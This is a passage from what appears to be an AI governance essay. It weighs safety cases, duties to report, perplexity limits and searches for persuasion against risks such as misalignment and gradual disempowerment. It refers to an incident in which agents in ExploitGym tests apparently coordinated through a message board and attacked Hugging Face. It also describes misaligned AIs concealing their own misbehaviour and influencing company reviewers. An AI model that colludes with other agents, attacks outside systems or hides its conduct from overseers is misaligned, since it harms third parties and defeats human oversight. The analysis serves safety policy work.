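| Internal use | Duty to report | Alert people when review has become a formality | Managers may ignore the warning |
| Persuasion | Open-ended search | Look for unexpected influence on users, and on the company's own reviewers | Effects may be slow, or spread across several companies |
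| Gradual disempowerment | Duty to report, and shared limits on AI relative to people | Point out particular decisions that are leaving human hands, and give society time to respond | Existing models may already be capable enough to replace many workers |

Safety cases would probably have made the most difference in July. OpenAI intended its agents to work separately, so a safety case for the ExploitGym tests would have had to claim that they did. If the people responsible for the tests had known about the message board that another team saw in May, they would have had a reason to stop well before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report could also have helped once the attack began, because the agents that objected to it would have had people to tell. A perplexity limit would not have limited the group's size, since a thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one.

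A duty to report is less reliable for misalignment because the AI that has to report may itself be misaligned. An AI that is hiding something has a strong reason not to report it, and an AI that searches for hidden dangers may overlook its own. A safety case is better here because the developer has to show that it would have noticed the misbehaviour, and can't treat silence as evidence of safety. It could show this, for instance, by testing with planted flaws, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for internal use.

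For persuasion, searching across many conversations is more useful than requiring the model to report it, because a model's effect on millions of people isn't visible in a single conversation. Company staff and outside researchers can do this search, though they would have to protect users' privacy.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest risk for these supplements to cover. OpenAI's proposed limits are the only supplement here that directly concerns how capable AI becomes relative to people, and Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only AI that is cheaper than people and good enough, and a limit high enough to allow useful products might allow that as well.
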